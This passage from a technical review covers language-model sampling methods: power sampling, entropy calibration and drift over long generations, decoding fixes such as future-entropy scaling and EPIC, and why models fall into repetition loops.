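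*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that people routinely choose precise words that rank low in the model's distribution, so truncation can exclude good choices even if the model is accurate. Truncating too much also brings back the faults of greedy decoding. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) reports that standard truncation methods still produce repetitive text with a narrow vocabulary.

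### Tasks with one right answer

Favouring probable text can help when a problem has one right answer. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and at each step a model assigns the right move a probability of .95 and divides the rest among various slips. A sample avoids every slip only 36 per cent of the time, while the mode is always correct. Searching for the mode removes the errors because they are scattered, as in the spelling example.

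Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, favour probable solutions without always choosing the most probable one. They raise the probability of every whole text to a power α and rescale the results to get what they call the power distribution. Setting α to 1 gives plain sampling, and increasing α concentrates the distribution on the most probable text.

Power sampling differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. In an example adapted from the power sampling paper, a model can give four solutions to a problem. One begins with "Let" and has a probability of .4. The other three begin with "We" and have a probability of .2 each.

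| Method | Begins with "Let" | Begins with "We" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Power sampling, α = 2 | 57% | 43% |

Lowering the temperature favours "We", the likelier first word. Power sampling favours "Let", because it leads to the likeliest whole solution.

Nobody can sample exactly from the power distribution of a real model, because rescaling would require summing over all possible texts. Karan and Du's program approximates it by repeatedly revising a draft. It picks a random point in the draft, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or discards the new version based largely on how probable it is. This generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. With α = 4, they obtained the following accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

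| Model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (post-trained) | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

A low temperature accounts for most of the improvement (19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B). Karan and Du also note that directly maximising likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning, and accuracy peaked at an intermediate value, α = 4.

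The evidence on open-ended tasks is mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests judged by another language model, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 8.59, while a low temperature reduced it to 5.29. But in 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried a similar way of sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Their method did poorly with human raters, even though it discarded every text more probable than the peak in their chart.

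Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that existing power samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing. In practice, they search for probable solutions. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, one sampler got 70.6 per cent on MATH500, and a simpler method that repeatedly kept the most probable of several partial solutions got 70.0 per cent.

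To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match it more closely. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into overly short answers, because shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. The approximate samplers avoid this collapse because they do not reach their target, much as a narrow beam search avoided the empty translations of 2019. The collapse could partly be a side effect of the fine-tuning. The instruction-tuned version did not collapse, and its accuracy was 78.4 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent with low-temperature sampling. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had trained it to give answers of a more suitable length.

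Power sampling also works less well on long solutions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3 and Llama base models. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 2.35 to 3.50 points over ordinary sampling, which already used a temperature of 0.6 and truncation. On the harder AIME problems, where answers could run to 8,192 tokens, the Qwen3 models showed no consistent gain. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent.

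Power sampling can also favour a wrong answer when the model assigns most of its probability to the right one. In the example with four solutions, suppose the one beginning with "Let" is wrong and the other three reach the same correct answer. Plain sampling gives the correct answer 60 per cent of the time, but power sampling with α = 4 gives it only 16 per cent.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that replacing ordinary sampling with power sampling before a majority vote lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. In a setting they examined closely, power sampling raised the total probability of correct solutions but raised that of the strongest wrong answer even more. A search for the most probable text does not account for how many other texts give the same answer, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues'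 semantic confidence counts all texts with the same answer together.

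## Does generated text drift with length, and do larger models drift less?

Unlike beam search and power sampling, plain sampling produces each text with exactly the probability the model gives it. So if plain samples get stranger as they get longer, the cause is the model's probabilities. Entropy calibration tests for this drift by comparing the model's entropy per step on text it generates with its log loss on human text.

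To run the test, a researcher generates thousands of texts from the model by plain sampling and averages the negative log-probability of the sampled token at each position, which estimates the model's entropy there. The same calculation on human texts gives the log loss at each position. If the model matched the distribution of human text exactly, the two averages would agree at every position. Cao and colleagues derive the test from ordinary calibration, in which a forecaster's expected error rate matches the actual one. Here, entropy is the expected loss under the model's own predictions, and log loss on human text is the actual loss.

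Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a bad model can still pass. The fifty-fifty coin model passes, although almost every row it writes is impossible. Opposite faults can also cancel out. If half of a model's texts were loops at 1 bit per token and the other half were gibberish at 9 bits, the average would be an unremarkable 5 bits.

### The first measurements

Braverman and colleagues first ran this comparison in 2019, on four models trained only to predict the next word. They had each model continue human text by plain sampling and measured its uncertainty at the 700th word, averaged over more than 500 continuations. For GPT-2, they used *New York Times* articles as the human text because OpenAI had not released the model's training or validation data.

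| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| Larger recurrent network | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2's uncertainty about each next word was equivalent to a choice among about 24 equally likely words on journalism and 61 on its own text, an increase from 4.6 to 5.9 bits per word. The number of equally likely words was 2.6 times as high on its own text, compared with 1.8 times for the shorter plain samples in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, though the two experiments used different human texts.

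Braverman and colleagues also worked out how large the drift could be. Let ε be the model's average divergence from human text per token, T the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. Then

|log loss − entropy per step| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality and is loose. With ε at 0.001 nats and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it allows a gap of 6.9 nats per token in a 200-token text. Entropy can be at most 10.8 nats per token, which occurs when all 50,000 tokens are equally likely, and the bound exceeds that maximum beyond about 500 tokens. A much tighter bound can't hold for every model, because the model that has a 1/T chance at each word of switching to random words has a gap close to this bound.

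In theory, one adjustable number is enough to remove the gap. We raise the probability of every whole text to the power 1 + α, rescale the results to sum to 1, and choose the α that gives the lowest log loss on human text. The log loss of the adjusted model over a whole text is

(1 + α) × A + log Z

where A is the original model's average loss on human texts and Z is the rescaling factor. As α changes, this expression changes at the rate A − B, where B is the original model's average loss on texts that the adjusted model writes. At the minimum the rate is zero, so A equals B, and it follows that the adjusted model's entropy equals its log loss. Setting α to zero gives back the original model, so the best α cannot make the log loss worse.

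Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The adjusted model is the same power distribution that Karan and Du approximate, but they chose an exponent of 4 because it worked well on mathematics. The exponent that calibrates a model is probably much closer to 1. We would expect overcorrection to produce the extra repetition that Zhang and colleagues found with an exponent of 4.

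### Nineteen base models

Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2025 with much larger models. They tested 19 base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (0.4 to 12 billion). Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 stories from an online writing forum and 5,000 solutions to programming problems. For each text, the model received 128 tokens of the human version and wrote up to 1,024 tokens by plain sampling.

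Log loss on the human texts stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025) found that models often predict English better with more context, up to at least 10,000 characters, which is longer than most of the texts in this experiment. Human writing therefore does not become harder to predict as it goes on. In all four families, however, the entropy of the models' own writing began near the log loss and rose with each stretch of text. A study by He and colleagues found no such trend, but their longest reported prefixes had 60 words, which may be too short for a slow rise to show.

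Cao and colleagues print excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B at different entropy levels. Below 1 nat per token, the model lists invented storms ("Tropical Storm Patty", "Hurricane Rupert") or recites the Wikipedia article on an episode of *The Office*. Around 2.5 nats, it writes plausible encyclopedia prose, though one passage reports a warming of "1iq Celsius". At 5 nats, it produces lines such as "Polymorphous wonders of the Cross Shades Align by universal rights", and at 7.6, fragments of web code. MAUVE, which scores how closely a set of texts resembles human text, was also lower when entropy was very low or very high.

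The researchers defined calibration error as the average entropy per step minus the average log loss. To see whether larger models have less of it, they fitted the error to a power of model size. If the exponent were 0, size would make no difference, and if it were −1, a model ten times larger would have a tenth of the error.

| Model families | Wikipedia and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about −0.2 |
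| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth requires a ten-billion-fold increase in scale, because (10^10)^−0.10 = 1/10. Halving it requires a thousandfold increase. Cao and colleagues express these increases in terms of training data, assuming that data and parameters grow together.

The researchers' summary, that larger models accumulate error at a similar rate to smaller ones, fits the older families better than the newer ones. Qwen2.5-72B has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest Qwen2.5. That difference in size roughly halves the error on prose, where the exponent is −0.13, and cuts it by more than 80 per cent on code, where the exponent is −0.35. The researchers suspect that the newer families improve faster because their developers finish training on cleaner, less varied text. They can't check this because only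 Pythia, of the four families, has public training details.

These results are some evidence against Schmidt's view that exposure bias is just poor generalisation. Larger models predict human text better, yet in the older families the gap between entropy and log loss on prose grew about as fast in large models as in small ones.

The models generated text at full precision, but the researchers scored it with copies compressed to four bits per weight, which may have affected the figures. A compressed copy predicts both the original model's text and human text slightly worse than the original does. These two effects partly cancel, and neither obviously explains a gap that grows with length.

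### Rare items as an explanation

To explain why more data helps so little, Cao and colleagues propose that models derail when they generate something they have barely learned, and that the supply of such things hardly shrinks as the training data grows. They illustrate this with a toy model that draws each word independently.

The toy model sees m training words and remembers how often each occurred. It then writes by drawing words in proportion to those counts. If it ever draws a singleton, a word that occurred exactly once in training, it derails for good, and every later step has C bits of extra entropy. Let q be the chance of drawing a singleton at each step. While q × t is small, the chance that the model has derailed by step t is about q × t, so

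entropy at step t ≈ normal entropy + q × t × C

If q is one in 10,000 and C is 4 bits, entropy is about 0.4 bits too high by the thousandth word. The total excess over the text grows with the square of the text's length, as in the worst case for imitation learning.

The value of q is the number of singletons divided by m. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the same fraction as the probability that the next word will be one the sample does not contain. It does so because a word removed at random from the sample is missing from the rest exactly when it was a singleton. If 200 of 1,000 words in a sample occur only once, the next word has about a 20 per cent chance of being new. So q is the rate at which the toy model writes words it has seen only once, and it also estimates how often human text contains words the model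 has never seen.

Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common word has a probability proportional to 1/i^a. A word is likely to be a singleton if its probability is about 1/m, since it then occurs about once in m draws. Solving 1/i^a ≈ 1/m gives i ≈ m^(1/a), up to a constant. The number of singletons therefore grows as m^(1/a), and dividing by m gives

q ∝ m^(1/a − 1)

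| Power-law exponent a | q after a thousandfold increase in data | Increase in data needed to cut q to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53% of its old value | 10^11 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 10^5 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3% | 100 |

When a is near 1, more data repeats old singletons but adds new ones in nearly the same proportion. Cao and colleagues measured an a of 0.918 for the Wikipedia articles, 1.114 for the stories and 1.5 for the code. With these values, the formula gives exponents of +0.09, −0.10 and −0.33, fairly close to those observed. They caution that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

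Caution is also warranted because the derivation requires a > 1. Otherwise, with an unlimited vocabulary, the probabilities add up to infinity. The Wikipedia figure is below 1, which is why the formula oddly predicts that more data increases the error. The researchers also measured a on the 5,000 most common words, whereas singletons are among the rarest.

The theory is about the amount of training data, but the experiment varied the number of parameters. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and the Pythia models all trained on the same text. Within each family, the number of singletons was therefore the same for every size, yet the error on code still fell as the models grew. This could be consistent with the theory if larger models learn more from a single occurrence, but the toy model doesn't include that effect.

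Actual tokens can't be the rare items either, because almost none of the around 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary would appear only once in trillions of tokens of text. Cao and colleagues suggest that concepts follow a similar power law, so some people, places and phrases will always appear only once in a model's training data. This is plausible, but nobody can yet count concepts the way we count words.

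The least secure assumption, which comes from the toy model, is that one rare item derails the language model permanently. The measurements do not test this, because average curves can't show whether a few texts collapse completely or all of them get slightly worse. He and colleagues found that a model partly recovered even from a scrambled prefix. A more direct test would insert rare but sensible items into human-written prefixes and measure how much, and for how long, the entropy of the continuation rises.

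### Why drift can go either way

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, seem to have found the opposite of Cao and colleagues' result. They measured the branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has at each step, in base and post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The branching factor usually fell as the text got longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. But they used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 and counted only the choices left after truncation.

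Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) show in *Mirostat* that the same model can drift in either direction. They had the smallest GPT-2, a base model, write 900-token texts with different amounts of truncation. With heavy truncation, the average surprise per token (minus the log of its probability) fell as the text went on, and the text became repetitive, which they call the boredom trap. With little or no truncation, surprise rose and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. At settings in between, surprise levelled off, as it did in the human text. Each curve averages only ten samples from one opening passage.

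That passage was about a wartime meeting between Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. One continuation, sampled with a nucleus threshold of 0.4, averaged 1.5 bits per token and kept returning to a cipher machine, "the Kriegsmarine's famous E-2". A plain sample averaged 6.3 bits and moved from Shannon to the Birmingham police and extradition to Bavaria. The human continuation averaged 5.3 bits.

Both drifts arise because each generated token becomes part of the prefix for the next prediction. Plain sampling regularly draws an unsuitable token from the tail of the distribution. The model then spreads its probability more widely, which makes another such token more likely. Greedy decoding always adds the most probable token, which usually carries less information than a person's choice would, so the text becomes more predictable and the next prediction more confident. Once the text is monotonous,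 no random draw can interrupt it. The amount of truncation determines which effect is stronger.

Yang and colleagues tested part of this account by replacing the beginning of a model's text with random tokens and letting the model continue. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped at the replacement and then fell again as the model went on writing. The jump supports the first half of the explanation, that strange text makes models less certain. The fall is evidence against permanent derailment, at least under truncation, which keeps removing the unlikely tokens that might prolong the disorder. Repeating the experiment with plain sampling would show whether base models also recover without truncation.

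Basu and colleagues proposed mirostat, a method to control the drift directly. It compares each token's surprise with a target and adjusts the k of top-k sampling to bring the next tokens closer to that target. This kept surprise steady over long texts. In a test with 43 raters, texts with a target of 3 bits did best, and more than half the raters took them for human writing. Yet the human passage about Shannon had 5.3 bits. GPT-2's text at 5 bits was about as surprising as good writing, but much of the surprise came from errors.

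### The cost of lowering entropy

Lowering the temperature is the obvious remedy when entropy is too high, but it can raise the log loss, as the four-word example from the beginning shows. Suppose the model's probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08 are exactly right, so that its entropy and log loss are both 1.75 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, its entropy falls to 1.35 bits, but its log loss rises to 1.91, because people still choose the rarer words as often as before and the model now gives those words too little probability.

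Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off in their base models. Each reduction in temperature, from 0.95 down to 0.8, lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text. Entropy and log loss matched at a similar temperature for models of different sizes, which may explain why people truncate large models about as much as small ones.

Instruction tuning similarly lowered entropy and raised log loss, so post-trained models can write long, coherent texts even though their base models drift. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen2.5 models, and the largest tuned ones overshot, with entropy below their log loss. In Llama 3, tuning instead appeared to increase calibration error. The researchers suspect a tokenization fault.

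Yang and colleagues also found that post-training narrows a model's choices, typically by a factor of two to five. Which stage has the most effect seems to depend on the model. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42 per cent and DPO later reduced it by 21 per cent, but in the 13-billion-parameter version DPO had the larger effect.

When a model has fewer plausible next tokens to choose from, the sampling method affects its output less. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with written reasoning before each answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

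| Model | Temperature 0.6, nucleus 0.9 | Temperature 1, nucleus 0.9 | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0 | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 |

With mild truncation and a low temperature, the large base model did as well as its tuned version. With plain sampling, the base model lost 14.5 points and the tuned version lost 2.6. The small base model lost 17 points from a lower starting level, which was nearly a third of its correct answers, compared with less than a fifth for the large one. Larger size seems to reduce the loss proportionally, although two models of slightly different versions are weak evidence. The small tuned model lost 12.5 points, so tuning does not always protect against plain sampling.

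### Lowering entropy without raising log loss

A low temperature is wasteful because it penalises every unlikely token, whether or not the token does any harm. An unusual but apt word and a meaningless fragment may have the same probability, but only the fragment is likely to derail the text. Cao and colleagues' method, future-entropy scaling, distinguishes them by what would follow. It adjusts the probability of each candidate token in this way:

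new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α) × e^(−α × future entropy)

A token's future entropy is the model's total uncertainty about the text that follows it. Suppose a common token has a probability of 90 per cent, a rare token has a probability of 10 per cent, and α is 0.05. If the rest of the text is equally uncertain after either token, the rare token's probability falls only slightly, to 9 per cent. If the rest of the text is 30 nats more uncertain after the rare token, its probability falls to about 2 per cent.

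Raising the probability of whole texts to a power changes each token's probability. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes the result as a low-temperature distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on how likely the possible continuations are. For a small α, that factor is close to e^(−α × future entropy). This formula approximates the correction that Braverman and colleagues could not compute. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses a related link between low-temperature and power sampling to reduce the computation that power sampling requires.

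Cao and colleagues prove that their method can calibrate a model without raising its log loss. The method works backwards from the last token. At each position, it chooses the α that minimises log loss on human text, then trains predictors of the future entropy that would follow each possible token. If the predictors have an average error of at most δ and the choice of α is nearly optimal, the remaining calibration error is at most about 2δ per token. The proof considers texts that begin with human tokens and end with the model's. Switching from human to model tokens one position earlier changes the expected loss very little, and summing these changes over the whole text gives the bound.

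The method would take far too much computation to use in practice. It needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary token, or about 51 million predictors for texts of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. Each predictor needs its own training data, which the model must produce by generating many continuations through to the end of the text. The theorem also assumes that such predictors can be accurate, which Cao and colleagues think is likely but did not test.

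Looking only a short way ahead takes much less computation. In 2019, Braverman and colleagues adjusted the probability of each candidate word according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. In the smaller recurrent network, this lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points, closing more than half of the perplexity gap between the model's own text and human text.

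Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, extended this to four tokens. Their method, EPIC, fits α on held-out text or on a larger model's writing. To avoid looking ahead from every token in the vocabulary, it first draws the random numbers that decide the sample. It then uses bounds on future entropy to find which candidates could still be sampled, and looks ahead only from those. Ahmed and Singh estimate that about four candidates per step are enough. The fitted α can be negative, which raises entropy where a model is too predictable.

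EPIC's entropy followed the log loss closely, while that of truncation methods did not, even after tuning. With GPT-5 judging stories, EPIC won 58 per cent of comparisons against min-p, a strong truncation method, while top-k sampling won 54 per cent and nucleus sampling 51 per cent. EPIC's stories also overlapped with one another less than the truncation methods' stories did, and about as little as stories written by people. On news summaries, EPIC won 56 per cent of comparisons and nucleus sampling won 52 per cent.

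The evidence that EPIC improves writing is modest. The judge scored the same set of texts ten times, which averages out the judge's inconsistency but not the random variation in which texts were sampled. The comparison also left out plain sampling at temperature 1, the method whose drift EPIC should correct.

EPIC answered 85.4 per cent of a random subset of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 79.3 per cent for greedy decoding and 74.4 per cent for nucleus sampling. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/82, which suggests that the subset had only 82 problems. If so, EPIC beat greedy decoding by five problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

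## Why do models fall into repetition?

Plain samples tend to become less predictable as they get longer, but text generated with greedy decoding or a low temperature often ends in a loop. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia base model the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, 82 per cent of its continuations fell into a repeating cycle.

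### How a loop sustains itself

Suppose a prefix reads "I love oranges. I love". Because "oranges" followed "I love" earlier in the prefix, the model gives it a higher probability than it did the first time. If greedy decoding picks "oranges", the prefix soon contains two copies of the sentence, and a third becomes even more probable.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probabilities of its tokens. They gave a base model with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikitext-103, sentences repeated 100 times. Over 90 per cent of the tokens already had a higher probability in the first repeat than in the original sentence, and the probabilities kept rising with further repeats until they levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, but the probabilities rose faster and further for sentences that were more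 probable to begin with, like those that greedy decoding produces.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the measurement to 200 repeats in eleven post-trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After the first repeat, the median token probability was above .95 in every model. After 200 repeats, the median ranged from about .998 in Llama-3.2-3B to about .99999998 in Gemma-2-9B.

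Whether a model falls into a loop can depend on very few tokens. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, found that 26.6 per cent of a Llama model's greedy continuations were mostly repetition. When they went back to where each loop began, replaced two tokens with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue, the share fell to 10.8 per cent.

### Confidence inside a loop

Suppose a model is repeating a 20-token sentence and gives every token a probability of .999. Fifty more copies, or 1,000 tokens, then have a joint probability of .37. At the perplexity that Holtzman and colleagues measured for human text, 1,000 tokens have a probability of about 1 in 2^3,600. Any search for probable text will therefore strongly favor the loop. High token probabilities don't indicate quality, because the model gives the fiftieth copy of a sentence a higher probability than the first,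 even though the fiftieth adds no information.

A model's growing confidence that a line will repeat may still be accurate. Suppose that one text in a thousand repeats the same line forever, and that in all other texts each line has a 10 per cent chance of repeating the line before it. After three repeats, the text is about equally likely to be either kind, so the chance of another repeat is 55 per cent. After five repeats, it is 99 per cent. An exact model of these texts would assign the same probabilities.

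In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on walks through a graph. When one training walk in a thousand went back and forth endlessly, the model's probability of turning back again rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those walks, it stayed roughly constant.

With plain sampling, a model that exactly matched the distribution of real text would loop only as often as real texts do. It is harder to explain why language models enter loops that people don't.

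### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attribute this to repetition in the training data. They took five collections of text, sorted the texts in each by how repetitive they were, divided each collection into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and with greedy decoding their output was over ten times as repetitive as their training data.

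The sorted parts could also differ in subject or style, so the researchers ran a more controlled test called repetition dropout. They trained on a full collection but hid 60 per cent of the repeated phrases from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier tokens. For a control model, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table compares the results with those of Xu and colleagues, whose other methods are explained below. Both groups trained on Wikitext-103 and used greedy decoding, but with different models and prompts.

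| Study | Training method | Repeated four-token sequences | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Ordinary | 32.6% | 22.0 |
| | Random tokens hidden | 22.7% | 23.5 |
| | Repetition dropout | 2.1% | 28.3 |
| | Human text | 0.3% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.7 |
| | Unlikelihood training | 7.6% | 26.0 |
| | DITTO | 22.0% | 24.3 |
| | Human text | 1.1% | – |

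Repetition dropout nearly eliminated the loops, while hiding tokens in general, as in the control, had much less effect. But repetition dropout also made predictions of human text worse, because earlier mentions of a topic help a model predict later ones. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier mentions from an ordinary model, it gave topic words noticeably lower probability.

This is good evidence that models learn to loop from repeated phrases, but the method stops the network from attending to those phrases rather than removing them from the data, so the result supports an explanation based on copying circuits just as well. Xu and colleagues also found that only 0.02 per cent of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before, yet a model trained on it kept raising the probability of repeated sentences. The model must have generalised from milder repetition, such as names and set phrases.

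### The training objective

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, attribute repetition to log loss. They argue that it puts too little weight on which token ranks first, although greedy decoding depends entirely on that, and that it trains the model to predict single tokens rather than to write whole texts. With greedy decoding, 43 per cent of the sequences in their base model's text were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text.

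They also found that when the model was given human-written text, its top prediction for the next word repeated one of the preceding 128 words 62 per cent of the time, while the actual next word did so only 49 per cent of the time. This does not show that the model's probabilities were wrong, because even an accurate model can make common words its top prediction more often than they occur, as with heads in the biased-coin example.

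Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for each word c that has already appeared and is not the correct next word:

penalty = −log(1 − p(c))

Unlikelihood training penalizes a model for giving probability to words that have already appeared in the text. The penalty is 1 bit if the model gives such a word a probability of .5, and 3.3 bits at .9. A second stage applies the same penalty to repeated sequences in text the model has generated. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the two stages together cut repetition from 44.2 to 7.6 per cent, though the text often had little to do with the prompt. The training also did not remove the underlying effect, in which a sentence becomes more probable each time it is repeated.

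Xu and colleagues' method, DITTO, stops repeated sentences from reinforcing themselves. It fine-tunes the model on artificially repeated sentences and trains it to halve the probability of each token with every repeat. Whole-sentence repetition fell from 14.5 to 2.9 per cent, and predictions of human text improved slightly. But 22 per cent of four-token sequences were still repeats, so a good deal of repetition does not depend on whole sentences reinforcing themselves.

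A remedy that changes the objective can work even if the objective did not cause the problem. Li and colleagues point out that their model with repetition dropout was also trained on log loss but seldom looped. They suggest that penalties on earlier words work mainly because some of those words are repeats. They tested this by applying ScaleGrad, which penalises all words already in the prefix, to only 19 per cent of the training words. Repetition fell from 32.6 to 6.9 per cent when they applied it to repeated words, and to 10.9 per cent when they applied it to randomly chosen words. Targeting repeats helped, but choosing words at random achieved most of the reduction, which weakens their case.

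### Copying circuits

The network-based explanation involves induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This helps a model reuse a name or continue a pattern, but it would also keep a repetitive loop going.

Researchers test which parts of a model cause repetition by switching them off. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that disabling the top 3 per cent of induction heads at the start of a loop sharply reduced repetition. But disabling more of them brought some of the repetition back, and disabling random heads also reduced repetition somewhat. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) identifies individual neurons that contribute to loops and attributes roughly 30 per cent of repetition to them.

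Mahaut and Franzon found that more than one mechanism can produce the same loop. They compared loops that the Pythia model started by itself after human text with loops that followed a prompt already containing two copies of the phrase. Two attention heads promoted copying in both cases, but in the spontaneous loops they reached full strength only after the text had begun to repeat. Until then, many heads each contributed a little. Copying circuits may therefore be a better explanation for why loops continue than for why they start.

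Networks of similar size trained on the same data can differ in how readily they fall into repetition. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared such models, all trained on the Pile. Each model saw only the last two tokens and always added the most probable next one. Starting from random pairs of tokens, Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token 43 per cent of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, also a transformer, 5 per cent. This is weak evidence about loops in ordinary text, where models see many more than two tokens, and it doesn't show which difference between the models was responsible.

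### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became rarer as developers fine-tuned models on instructions, but this training alone was not enough to prevent them. Li and colleagues measured greedy output from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The share of repeated four-token sequences was 38.5 per cent in the original model and 8.9 per cent after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. It was 36.8 per cent after fine-tuning on instructions made from Wikipedia articles, which contain more repetition.

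The problem returned with reasoning models, which developers post-train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Pipis and colleagues tested several of them on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, sampling 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as a loop if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and the 32-billion version in 37 per cent. The ordinary instruction-tuned versions of some of the models hardly looped.

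OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4 per cent. The student also looped more on hard problems (51 per cent) than on easy ones (13 per cent). Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause, because a student that had learned its teacher's distribution exactly would loop no more often than the teacher.

One example of how models can fall into repetition uses a graph in which five paths lead away from a junction and only one reaches the goal. The training walks take the right path with probability .7 and return to the start with probability .3. A model that can't tell the paths apart divides the .7 equally, giving each path .14. These probabilities are calibrated, because each path is the next step in 14 per cent of cases. But returning to the start is now the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it every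 time. When a transformer was trained on such walks, it reached the goal only 5 per cent of the time with greedy decoding, less often than it would have by guessing.

Raising the temperature gets the model out of the loop but does not help it identify the right path. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model took 67 steps on average at temperature 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. In another version, all five paths were equally good at each visit, but the model gave some a slightly higher probability and kept returning to them. Because this error was small, sampling raised accuracy from 44 to about 99 per cent without making the walks longer than they should be. The real reasoning models look more like the first case, because their loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer solutions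 than their teacher.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, tested a wider range of models on 700 tasks designed to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Loops of repeated statements occurred mostly in reasoning models, at a rate of 45 per cent in the worst one, compared with under 3 per cent in every base and instruction-tuned model. Loops of repeated digits were common in all three kinds of model and persisted at temperature 1. Unlike Pipis and colleagues, they found no clear relation between looping and model size, but they compared models from many families with different training. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, repeated itself in two of ten samples on a long Chinese task, but in none on three other tasks.

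### When sampling and penalties fail

Nucleus sampling can make a loop impossible to leave. Suppose that each token of a repeating 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.95. Plain sampling completes another copy only 36 per cent of the time, so it soon leaves the loop. But with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, the repeating token fills the nucleus by itself. It is the only candidate at every step, so the loop never ends, which Chen and Wang call a lock.

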